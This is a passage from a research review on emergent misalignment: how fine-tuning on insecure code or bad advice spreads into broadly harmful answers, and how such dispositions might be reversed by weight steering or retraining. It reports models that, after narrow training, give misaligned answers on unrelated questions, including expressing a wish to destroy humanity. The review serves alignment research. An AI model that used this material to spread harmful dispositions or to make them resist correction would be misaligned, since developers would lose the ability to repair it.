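The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, so for the inputs (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) the spillover would be 75% instead of 90%. So the optimiser can change the amount of spillover even when the data and model are the same. Awasthi and colleagues used Adam in their experiments, and spillover still increased with the overlap.

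Their experiments did not include language models. They call their account a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and of cases such as a model that adopts a 19th-century persona after learning archaic bird names, but say that confirming it would require studying real fine-tuning in more detail.

### What happens after the first step

Low overlap at the start may not protect a model if training goes on for long enough. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied fine-tuning on harmless tasks that weakens safety training. They began with the familiar argument that a random update would almost entirely miss a small set of sensitive directions. Real updates aren't random, however, and the gradient changes direction as the weights move. After training for a short time *t*, the weights have moved by approximately

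−*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg*

where *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives. Even if *g* is perpendicular to every sensitive direction, *Hg* may not be.

If the first gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions, movement along them grows in proportion to training time *t*, and the harm grows in proportion to *t*². If the overlap comes only from curvature, the movement grows with *t*² and the harm with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

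Springer and colleagues describe this decline as inevitable, but their proof covers only early training and assumes that *Hg* points into the sensitive directions. They did not test this assumption because doing so required too much computation. They showed that curvature can cause spillover, but how often it does so in practice remains unclear.

They did measure a simpler overlap score in models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. In full fine-tuning, risky financial advice and bad medical advice scored about the same as openly harmful data, while most harmless datasets scored much lower. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The score also rises with the length of the weight change, so even in full fine-tuning, some of the difference could be due to how far the weights moved.

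Researchers may not be able to prevent this spread by keeping updates away from the sensitive directions if training on ordinary tasks needs the same directions. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* concluded that safety and general learning don't occupy distinct linear subspaces of weight space.

### Gradient overlap in a language model

The most direct measurement of overlap comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, who studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He paired misaligned and aligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data and defined a margin:

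margin = average log *P*(misaligned answer) − average log *P*(aligned answer)

He then calculated how the first training step on various texts would move this margin.

| Data for the first step | Cosine with the gradient of the margin |
|---|---|
| Code with security flaws | 0.019 |
| Harmless chat | 0.023 |
| Flawed code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.032 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

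Steps based on real text overlapped with the margin thousands of times more than a random direction did. This supports the idea that gradients from unrelated texts share components, but the cosines were still small. For two inputs of equal length in the linear model, a cosine of 0.02 would mean 2% spillover. Total spillover could be larger, because the margin compares two answers and anything that makes both more likely cancels out.

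A bigger problem for any account based on overlap alone is that harmless chat overlapped with the margin more than flawed code did, although researchers associate only the flawed code with emergent misalignment. When Nadaf compared the same code with and without an educational framing, the version without it pushed the margin further towards misalignment. The difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions had in common, and it did not appear in the answers the models wrote after training.

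Removing the suspected persona directions from the weight gradient also had no effect. When Nadaf projected them out throughout fine-tuning, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the intervention. Either these were the wrong directions, or training could produce the same behaviour through others. His results come from a single model, so they may not apply more widely.

Experiments on factual edits show a trade-off between making an edit succeed and keeping it local. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports on 10,000 edits to LLaMA and GPT-J. The edits that were easiest to make disturbed unrelated facts the most, while those that tended to fail did little damage. This is partly to be expected, since a failed edit has often changed very little.

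### A changed output is not yet a disposition

Overlap predicts that outputs on other inputs will change, but not that the changes will be coherent. A model trained on bad medical advice might start using more medical words in recipes, write shorter answers about history and become slightly less accurate at maths. These changes would count as spillover without amounting to a general tendency to give harmful advice.

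*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how much character traits shift when the training data doesn't target any trait. The researchers fine-tuned three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on sets of examples designed to be neutral. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did, and far less than training on the trait itself. A study without a neutral comparison could therefore mistake the ordinary effects of fine-tuning for the spread of something specific the model learned from the examples.

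Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for the more coherent changes. On the "accumulation" account, a change spreads as a by-product of optimisation, because directions that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. On the "inference" account, the model infers from bad advice what kind of author it is imitating, and it uses its representation of that author on every topic.

The two accounts are compatible. Gradient overlap can explain why a weight change affects other inputs, and the meaning of the shared component determines how it affects them. If the shared component represents answer length, answers will become longer or shorter everywhere. If it represents a careless or malicious author, training on bad medical advice could make the model's financial advice worse too. The adapter that added nearly the same vector to every text, and made a model generally cautious, is an example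 of the second kind, in which the shared component represents a trait of the author.

### Why training may settle on the broad change

When every fine-tuning example is about medicine, a change that affects all prompts can fit the examples as well as one that affects only medical prompts. One hypothesis is that training tends to produce the broad change because it is simpler, meaning it requires less movement of the weights or less information to describe.

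A linear model shows when this would happen. Suppose every prompt has the same component of length 3, and medical prompts also have a medical component of length 1. We want to raise the output on medical prompts by *d*.

| Weight change | On the always-on component | On the medical component | Length | Effect on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.33*d* | 0 | 0.33*d* | *d* |
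| Limited to medicine | 0 | *d* | *d* | 0 |
| Shortest | 0.3*d* | 0.1*d* | 0.32*d* | 0.9*d* |

The medical-only change must be about three times as long as the unconditional one. Gradient descent finds the shortest change, which is mostly unconditional. Training on more medical examples doesn't confine the change to medical prompts. If every prompt also has an independent component of length 1, other prompts receive 82% of the change after training on one medical example and 90% after training on 100.

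A penalty on weight movement would also favour the broad change, because it moves the weights less than the narrow one does. This would explain why keeping the weights close to their starting point does so little to stop a change from spreading.

The result reverses if the medical component has length 3 and the always-on component has length 1. The shortest change then affects other prompts by only 10% of *d*. So the hypothesis implies that a lesson should stay narrow when the model represents its topic strongly compared with whatever the topic shares with other prompts. In the rank-1 example about cooking and medicine, the two components were equally long, so the broad and narrow edits had the same length.

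A few counterexamples can reduce the spread. If we add ten prompts on other topics to the 100 medical examples and require their outputs to stay the same, the change on new non-medical prompts falls from 90% to 9%. The shortest weight change becomes three times as long because it now has to use the medical component. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the constant vector.

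Training may also favour the broad change because it is faster to learn. In the linear example, the first training step moves the always-on weight three times as far as the medical weight, and the always-on component accounts for nine-tenths of the improvement. In experiments with simulated languages, Ren found that networks learned simpler rules faster. If training stops once the examples fit well enough, it is more likely to produce the solution that is fastest to learn, even if a narrower one exists.

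Research on emergent misalignment provides some indirect evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to push one narrow fine-tuning run towards other solutions. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better on other topics. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the internal activations for training and test prompts more similarly when those activations had overlapped more beforehand. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a limited search can't show that narrow solutions are rare, and they didn't compare the lengths of broad and narrow weight changes.

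"Simpler" is also much harder to define for a neural network than for a linear model. The shortest weight change, the lowest-rank one and the one that training reaches first can all be different. Some theories explain why neural networks generalise by a preference for simpler models among those that fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that these theories lack a proof linking an individual model's simplicity to how well it generalises. The case for broad dispositions has the same gap. In the linear model, the broad change is shorter because we chose a large always-on component, but nobody has shown that language models generally have the corresponding structure.

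## When does a narrow lesson become a broad disposition?

The linear model shows how a lesson about one topic could spread, but only experiments can show how often and how far this happens in language models. Training a model on bad advice usually makes its advice worse on other subjects too, and the size of this effect is fairly predictable from how well the model learned the original lesson. Training on insecure code has a much less consistent effect, and some edits mostly stop working when someone rewords the prompt.

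### Insecure code and archaic bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. The experiment became the standard example of emergent misalignment.

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the data and repeats part of the experiment. Each of the 6,000 training examples pairs an ordinary coding request with a program that has a security flaw, such as giving too many users permission to change a file. Nothing in the text mentions the flaw. A control set pairs the same requests with safe programs, to test whether the flaws are what makes a model misbehave.

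The test consists of eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. A second language model scores each answer out of 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

By this measure, training on insecure code made about 20% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned and about 50% of GPT-4.1's, but only 4.7% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Drake and Eberstadt got 6.6% when they repeated the Qwen2.5-Coder experiment. They found a rate of 3.4% in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was 3.3 percentage points higher than after training on safe code. The flaws in the code therefore caused nearly all of the effect in that model, but the same flaws had much larger effects in some models than in others.

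Weird generalisation, which Zhang and colleagues list as a related phenomenon, doesn't require harmful data. Training on archaic bird names taught a model a narrow vocabulary, but the model also adopted a 19th-century persona on other topics. The names are harmless, so the effects of training can spread without releasing a harmful tendency that safety training had held back.

Turner and colleagues later released datasets of bad advice in which the harm is obvious. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on these datasets and also had the examples rated for how openly harmful they were.

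| Training data | Harm rating of examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Good medical advice produced a rate of only about 1%. The extreme-sports examples were the most openly harmful but had less than a third of the effect of the bad medical ones, so openness alone doesn't determine how far a lesson spreads. These results come from single training runs, and the order of the three kinds of advice might change in a repeat. The gap between code and medical advice is better supported, because further runs on insecure code also stayed near zero and bad medical advice had a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, at about 24%.

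### A line linking in-domain and out-of-domain rates

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured each disposition both on the subject of the training data and on other subjects. This distinguishes a model that learned a lesson weakly from one that learned it well but applies it narrowly, which a single rate can't do.

They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which is a state-space model. The fine-tuning taught two dispositions, giving unsafe advice and sycophancy. The models learned to give unsafe advice from medical or extreme-sports examples, such as an answer telling a beginner to start skateboarding on flights of stairs without protective gear. The tests for unsafe advice also covered cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social problems. The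 models learned sycophancy from legal or medical examples.

The researchers varied the learning rate by a factor of a million. In the larger Qwen model they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it and several other settings. Some of the resulting models had barely learned the lesson, while others showed the disposition in nearly every answer. Across these models, the in-domain rate *p*ᵢₙ and the out-of-domain rate *p*ₒᵤₜ approximately followed

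Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so moving from 84% to 98% is about as big a step as moving from 50% to 84%. The slope β determines how much the out-of-domain rate rises as the in-domain rate rises, and the intercept α is the out-of-domain value when the in-domain rate is 50%.

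A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite probit. To avoid this, the researchers added 0.5 to the number of answers showing the disposition and 1 to the total number of answers, so 0 out of 256 became 0.5 out of 257.

A single line fitted to all five models had an *R*² of at least 0.9 in each of the 14 main pairings of a training subject with a test subject, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the out-of-domain values. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, *R*² was 0.97. Some of this fit is expected, because a very low learning rate keeps both rates low and a higher one raises both. It is more surprising that models from four families, including a state-space model, lie close to the same line.

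Some results depart from the pooled lines. When the researchers trained OLMo on extreme sports and tested it on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The same improvement in in-domain learning therefore came with a much smaller change in OLMo's medical advice than in the other models'. Predictions for models left out of the fit were also less accurate than one might expect from the pooled *R*² values.

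The rates depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two sets of criteria on about 547,000 answers. Their own criteria classed 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while those of Betley and colleagues classed only 4.3% as misaligned. Yet the slope for medical advice and home repairs stayed between about 0.56 and 0.70 under every version of the judge they tried. Comparing slopes between studies is therefore safer than comparing rates.

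### Why the points might fall on a line

A simple model would produce exactly this relationship. Suppose training raises a single number *s* inside the network, and the network gives unsafe advice whenever *s* exceeds a threshold that differs from prompt to prompt. If the thresholds for medical prompts follow a bell curve with average *a*₁ and spread σ₁, and those for home repairs follow one with average *a*₂ and spread σ₂, then

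Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ) = (*s* − *a*₁)/σ₁ and Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) = (*s* − *a*₂)/σ₂

Solving the first equation for *s* and putting the result into the second gives a straight line with slope σ₁/σ₂ and intercept (*a*₁ − *a*₂)/σ₂. Changing any setting that affects only *s* moves the network along this line.

Mukherjee and colleagues found much the same when they varied the training of whole models. A lower learning rate, more weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) or a shorter run reduced out-of-domain harm mainly by reducing in-domain learning. In the larger Qwen model, changing the weight decay altered the slopes by at most 0.13. These results fit the theory that keeping the weights close to their starting point weakens a lesson without making it much narrower.

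For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal. In the threshold model, this would mean that prompts about law and finance have similar thresholds for agreeing with the user. Perhaps sycophancy depends less on the subject than unsafe advice does, because a model can agree with a user's opinion on any subject.

The fit doesn't prove that a single number controls the behaviour, because other models could produce a similar curve. It also doesn't show what the number represents, which could be a character trait or just a looser habit of leaving out warnings.

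### Training only some of the layers

Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the bottom three layers, nearest the input, and 0.37 when they trained the top three, nearest the output.

If the intercept is zero, the out-of-domain probit is the slope times the in-domain probit. An in-domain rate of 84% has a probit of 1, so a slope of 0.63 gives an out-of-domain rate of about 74%, and a slope of 0.37 gives about 64%.

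Below 50%, the order reverses. An in-domain rate of 16% would lead to 26% with the steeper slope and 36% with the shallower one. A shallow slope therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow lesson, and the effect on actual rates also depends on the intercept.

The researchers checked this by pairing runs on the same model, one that trained the top layers and one that trained the bottom layers, when both had reached nearly the same in-domain rate. Across 1,450 comparisons, the out-of-domain rate was typically 2 points lower with the top layers. But in the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, it was typically 28 points lower. Training only the top layers therefore reduces the out-of-domain rate most when the model has learned the narrow lesson well.

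Training the top layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Training the bottom layers sometimes spread the lesson more than training the whole model did. In OLMo, with medical training and extreme-sports questions, the slopes were 1.15 for the bottom layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the top layers.

In the threshold model, training the top layers might raise both the shared number and a second number that affects only medical prompts. If training the bottom layers raises only the shared number, then for the slope to drop from 0.63 to 0.37, the medical number must rise about 0.7 times as fast as the shared one. This resembles the linear model with an always-on component and a medical component, but nobody has found the two numbers in a real network.

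The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the bottom layers have broader effects, though they might because more of the network comes after them. When Mukherjee and colleagues added a direction for unsafe advice to the activations of the larger Qwen model, it had its strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layers where a disposition is easiest to trigger may not be the ones where training spreads it furthest.

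The pattern extends beyond harmful dispositions, but not to all dispositions. When the same model was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the slope linking accuracy on these questions to accuracy on other sources and languages again fell with depth. But sycophancy spread about equally from the bottom and top layers.

### Does a lower rank make the lesson broader?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that LoRA rank hardly affects the slope. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice at ranks from 1 to 256, the slopes differed from those of full fine-tuning by at most 0.13.

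Drake and Eberstadt seem to contradict them. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, and broad misalignment fell towards zero as the rank rose.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Training on code makes a model answer some ordinary questions with a program, which can hide misalignment. This doesn't explain the trend, because the rate of misalignment also fell among prose answers.

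But each row comes from one training run, and the differences between neighbouring ranks are not much larger than the variation between experiments. Rank 32, for example, gave 5.1% in this table but 3.4% in the main comparison. The contrast with full fine-tuning is more reliable. Full fine-tuning gave a rate of 0.3%, which stayed near zero in each of four repeated runs and when the researchers changed the learning rate and the length of training.

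The disagreement shrinks when we compare the experiments at the same model size. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their test with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. They therefore found no rank effect at the size Mukherjee and colleagues tested, although an effect would be hard to detect with rates so close to zero.

The training data may matter even more. Full fine-tuning on insecure code kept the lesson narrow in the 32-billion-parameter model, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers about 22% of the time. On this evidence, high rank doesn't generally prevent broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt didn't train with LoRA on bad medical advice, and Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train on code, so neither team tested the other's main case.

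They also measured different things. A lower out-of-domain rate can come from a shallower slope or from weaker learning along the same line. The rate of insecure code in the table rises overall, so weaker learning is not an obvious explanation, but this rate is too low and erratic to give a good estimate of the slope.

The two results are therefore compatible. Rank has little effect on how broadly a 14-billion-parameter model generalizes from bad medical advice, but it may have a large effect on how broadly at least one 32-billion-parameter model generalizes from insecure code. Training the larger model on bad medical advice at several ranks would show whether the difference comes from the data or the model's size.

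To explain their result, Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for writing flawed code, so training uses a general misalignment direction that the model already has. A higher rank makes this shortcut unnecessary. In support, they found that the shift in the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the misalignment direction at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. They also tested the model at intervals during full fine-tuning and never found more than 0.75% of answers misaligned, so it doesn't seem to have passed through a broadly misaligned phase before its behaviour became narrower.

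The capacity argument is weak if "too little room" means too few trained numbers. Even at rank 1, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million of them, and training 13 numbers was enough to raise a model's maths score. The argument would have to be that each matrix has too few independent directions. The evidence for the shortcut is also only partly specific to insecure code. Before training, moving the activations along the misalignment direction improved the model's predictions of insecure code, but it improved predictions of secure code about 70% as much.

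The capacity argument doesn't hold for every model either. Drake and Eberstadt note that researchers at OpenAI made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code. They suggest that insecure code might lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, but they couldn't measure this. A developer can't assume that full fine-tuning will keep such a lesson narrow in a new model.

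### Lessons that stay narrow

Some of the clearest examples of narrow changes come from weight-space programming, in which one language model edits another's weights directly, without gradient descent. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave leading models 16 examples of a simple word task, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word, and asked them to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B to do the task without examples in the prompt.

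Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed about 8,500 of the small model's 494 million weights. In the runs Claude finished, average accuracy on new words reached 88.5%, similar to fine-tuning. But the test used a fixed format with the labels "Input" and "Output", and switching to a question-and-answer format made a large difference.

| Method | Accuracy with the new wording |
|---|---|
| Direct edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 13% |
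| Rank-1 fine-tuning | 48% |
| Original model with 16 examples in the prompt | 89% |

The weights show why. In its simplest form, the edit takes a nearly unused neuron and gives it new input weights *k* and a new output vector *v*. When the neuron receives the vector *x*, it adds approximately

(*k* · *x*)² *v*

to the residual stream. The editing model chooses *k* so that *k* · *x* is about 1 at the end of a prompt in the expected format. If a different wording reduces this to 0.3, the neuron adds only 9% of *v*. A rank-1 edit without the square would still add 30%.

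These neurons detect the format more than the task. In the edits that worked this way, the strongest neurons had a typical activation of 6.1 on their own task, 4.0 on other tasks in the same format and zero on ordinary text. A neuron for capitals might therefore also respond to past-tense prompts.

An edit can thus be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. Skianis and Likas found that edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon reduced the small model's accuracy on the other five tasks by 13 points on average, even though the prompts for those tasks included examples. Two of the edits in this average changed only 4,478 weights. But small edits did little harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights made the model more than 5% worse by a standard measure of this ability, whereas 5 of the 14 edits to more than 10 million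 weights did.

Much of the sensitivity to wording came from the instructions given to GPT-6 Astra. When the researchers told it that they would score its edits on four wordings, average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. The typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights. But accuracy was only 21% on five wordings it had not seen, so the edits had mostly become just broad enough to cover the listed wordings. Fine-tuned models did no better than 30% on the same five, so gradient descent doesn't guarantee breadth either.

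We can infer little about whether bad advice would spread from a model that names capitals only in one format, because word tasks are not dispositions. The experiment does show that a small edit can be highly selective when someone designs it to be. Gradient descent is not designed to make selective edits, and when all the training prompts share a feature with other prompts, it tends to use that feature.

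An attempt to train good dispositions failed in a different way. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) wanted small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to correction. He used larger models to write examples of this behaviour. He worked with five models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters, either training them or studying ways to adjust them without training.

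Training Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples raised its score on a set of programming problems from 14.6% to 29.9%, but only because the test cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model scored 36% and the trained model 28%. A large gain on a test of self-awareness also disappeared when Sadasivan scored both models under the same conditions.

The model learned to use careful-sounding phrases such as "let me reconsider", but after training it corrected itself only 7.5% of the time when a user pointed out a mistake, down from 10.5%. A larger model trained on French cooking adopted the style of its examples but included fewer of the facts that a good answer needed, even though the examples contained the right facts.

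This failure is more likely due to a missing skill than to model size alone, since Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Giving unsafe advice requires no new skill, because a model can leave out a warning even if it can't judge the danger. To correct a mistake, however, it must be able to find it. This explanation fits the evidence that small edits mostly bring out behaviour a model can already produce.

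The training data could also have caused the failure. In Sadasivan's data, 89% of the larger models' responses were essays rather than code, which would make any model worse at programming tests. The warm openings and headings were similar across examples while the facts kept changing, so style was the easiest thing to learn. So although this method failed in small models, the experiments don't show that small models can't acquire good dispositions.

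### Character, prior tendencies and training data

One explanation of emergent misalignment, the inference account, treats the author's character as a latent variable, which the model must infer because the text doesn't state it. The shared probit line fits this explanation, since a single change in character could raise both rates. Drake and Eberstadt provide more direct evidence. They took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This raised the share of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small but appeared on all eight test questions.

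Their other measurements are harder to reconcile with a single misaligned character. They estimated separate directions for models trained on insecure code and on the three kinds of bad advice, then corrected for activations varying far more in some directions than in others. The directions for code and medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. If training selects a character, different data must select rather different characters. The experiment with Wikipedia questions also gave approximately straight lines, even though reading comprehension doesn't involve a character.

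A second explanation is that misalignment depends partly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues scored pretrained and misaligned models' answers to the same questions. On two large question sets, models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data tended to do worse on the questions where the pretrained model had done worse, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. Existing tendencies therefore influence where misalignment appears but leave most of the variation unexplained.

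Differences between models also suggest that the training data doesn't fully determine how broadly a lesson generalizes. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, it wrote about twice as much insecure code as the control, but only 1.7% of its other answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control. The difference was not quite statistically significant. Gemma had learned to write insecure code, but the effect stayed mostly narrow.

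But the data matter, sometimes in ways that the character explanation doesn't predict. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, as expected, but even the upvoted ones caused some. A popular and presumably helpful answer gives little reason to infer a bad author. Fine-tuning may cause some of the damage by wearing away earlier safety training, whatever the examples contain.

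The three explanations are compatible, and each accounts for a different part of the evidence. Existing representations limit what a small edit can easily bring out, the data determine which of those representations training strengthens, and "character" is a reasonable description when the resulting changes form a coherent pattern. None of the explanations yet lets a developer inspect a new dataset and predict how broadly training on it will change a model's dispositions.

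Drake and Eberstadt have proposed a test that might help. After full fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the training loss still depended on the misalignment direction. The values were 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine, which is also the order of the misalignment rates. With only four datasets, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 times. They also took these measurements after training had finished, when a developer could test the models' answers instead.

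## Can a disposition be reversed, and can it be made to resist?

Since developers can't yet predict how broadly a dataset will change a model, they need ways to repair the model afterwards or make it harder to change. Repair works fairly well. A few thousand good examples from almost any subject can remove most emergent misalignment, and subtracting the right weight difference can weaken a trait. Making a disposition resist later training is much harder, and developers can't confirm that they've succeeded just by testing the model's answers.

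### Subtracting a disposition

If a small weight change acts roughly linearly, subtracting it should have the opposite effect from adding it. A developer could therefore fine-tune a copy of a model to be sycophantic and subtract the weight difference from the original. But that difference also contains everything else the copy learned from the examples, such as their length and format. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, cancel these side effects by fine-tuning two copies, one for a behaviour and one for its opposite:

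*v* = (*w*⁺ − *w*) − (*w*⁻ − *w*) = *w*⁺ − *w*⁻

Here *w* stands for the original weights, *w*⁺ for the weights after training on the behaviour, and *w*⁻ for the weights after training on its opposite. The steered model has the weights

*w′* = *w* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Increasing the first shortens its answers, and increasing the second makes it more agreeable. The sycophantic examples are short, and training on them changes the weights by (3, 1). The opposite examples are equally short, and training on them changes the weights by (3, −1). Subtracting (3, 1) from the original weights would make the model less agreeable but also much more long-winded. The contrast between the two changes is (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2), which affects only agreeableness.

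To get the training data, Fierro and Roger gave a model simple questions and a system prompt that asked for the trait or its opposite. They then trained LoRA adapters on the answers without the system prompt. The resulting direction also works on models fine-tuned from the same original.

A developer can move the weights only so far in either direction. The slope's effect changes sign with α, which is why subtraction can reverse a trait, but the curvature's effect does not. The slope of the loss on ordinary text is already close to zero, so the curvature dominates and the model gets worse whether the developer adds or subtracts. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the strength of their edits.

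Fierro and Roger compared their method, weight steering, with activation steering that used persona vectors from the same kind of data. They tested sycophancy on questions further from the training examples than those in earlier work on activation steering. They found activation steering surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model claimed and not just its tone. They got similar results with a model trained on maths problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. They tested it on problems where the user's suggestion was always wrong, and weight steering made the model less likely to go along with it.

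The methods also differed on an "evil" trait. Activation steering had less effect when the model had to choose directly between an ethical and an unethical option. When the model reasoned in writing first, activation steering more often produced reasoning that didn't match the final answer. This may be because a weight edit can act differently on different inputs, whereas activation steering adds the same persona vector for every input.

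In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had learned never to refuse a maths question and tried to make it refuse harmful requests again, including some phrased as maths problems. They had only blatantly harmful questions to train on. Weight steering worked, but activation steering on the same data did not. Mixing the harmful questions and refusals into the maths training also generalised surprisingly far, so a developer who still controls the training may not need weight steering.

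Weight steering's main weakness seems to be poor selectivity. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares it with a method that edits only the parts of a network involved in refusal. At settings where both methods made models refuse equally many harmful requests, weight steering almost always made them refuse more harmless ones. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, but it points to a risk that Fierro and Roger tested only lightly, with narrow multiple-choice questions. In an informal test by a reader of their work, a variant of weight steering beat a carefully written prompt and five other steering methods but lost to eight methods that act on activations.

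Fierro and Roger point out that people have to write or recognise the examples of good and bad behaviour, so the resulting direction may capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can spot.

### Repair by retraining

A more direct repair is to fine-tune the model again on good answers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the good answers have to be on the same subject as the bad ones. They built twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts, with a good and a bad answer to every prompt.

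Researchers trained three open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the bad answers from one dataset. Then they added a fresh LoRA adapter, trained it on the good answers from one of twelve datasets, and tested the models on 240 prompts from 29 subject areas. Most of the repairs reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever datasets the researchers had used to cause the misalignment and to repair it. For example, training on good summaries of sports texts typically repaired a model that had learned to give bad medical advice.

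The damage had depended much more on the task. A model trained on bad tutoring was usually most misaligned when tutoring, even in other subjects, and less so when summarising. Askin and colleagues suggest that repair is easier than damage because these models had received extensive safety training beforehand.

A repair took one pass through the 4,100 examples, or about 256 training steps. The researchers tested only this amount, so the experiment doesn't show how few examples would be enough. Their tests of distillation, in which one model (the teacher) supervises the training of another (the student), suggest that the prompts can be much less varied. An aligned teacher restored students almost to their original behaviour using a set of only 240 prompts.

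In one version of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. An aligned teacher could repair a misaligned student this way even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had caused the misalignment, because the student copied the teacher's probabilities rather than the text.

Moving a model along a single direction was less effective at removing a disposition. In a small network trained on an artificial language, Askin and colleagues labelled one of two valid answers to each problem as misaligned. Adding a misalignment direction to the aligned network's activations reduced its share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned network's activations only reduced its share of misaligned answers from 42% to 32%. A direction that can produce a disposition may therefore be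 too narrow to remove it once training has spread the change across many weights.

### Erased or covered?

A repair might erase a disposition by undoing the weight change that caused it. It might instead cover the disposition with a second change that outweighs the first. To distinguish the two, let *E* be the first change and *U* the later one, both written as lists of numbers. The share of the first change that the later one reverses is

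−(*U* · *E*) / ‖*E*‖²

If *E* is (1, 0), a later change of (−1, 0) gives 1, which means complete reversal. A later change of (0, 1) gives 0, even if it restores the original behaviour.

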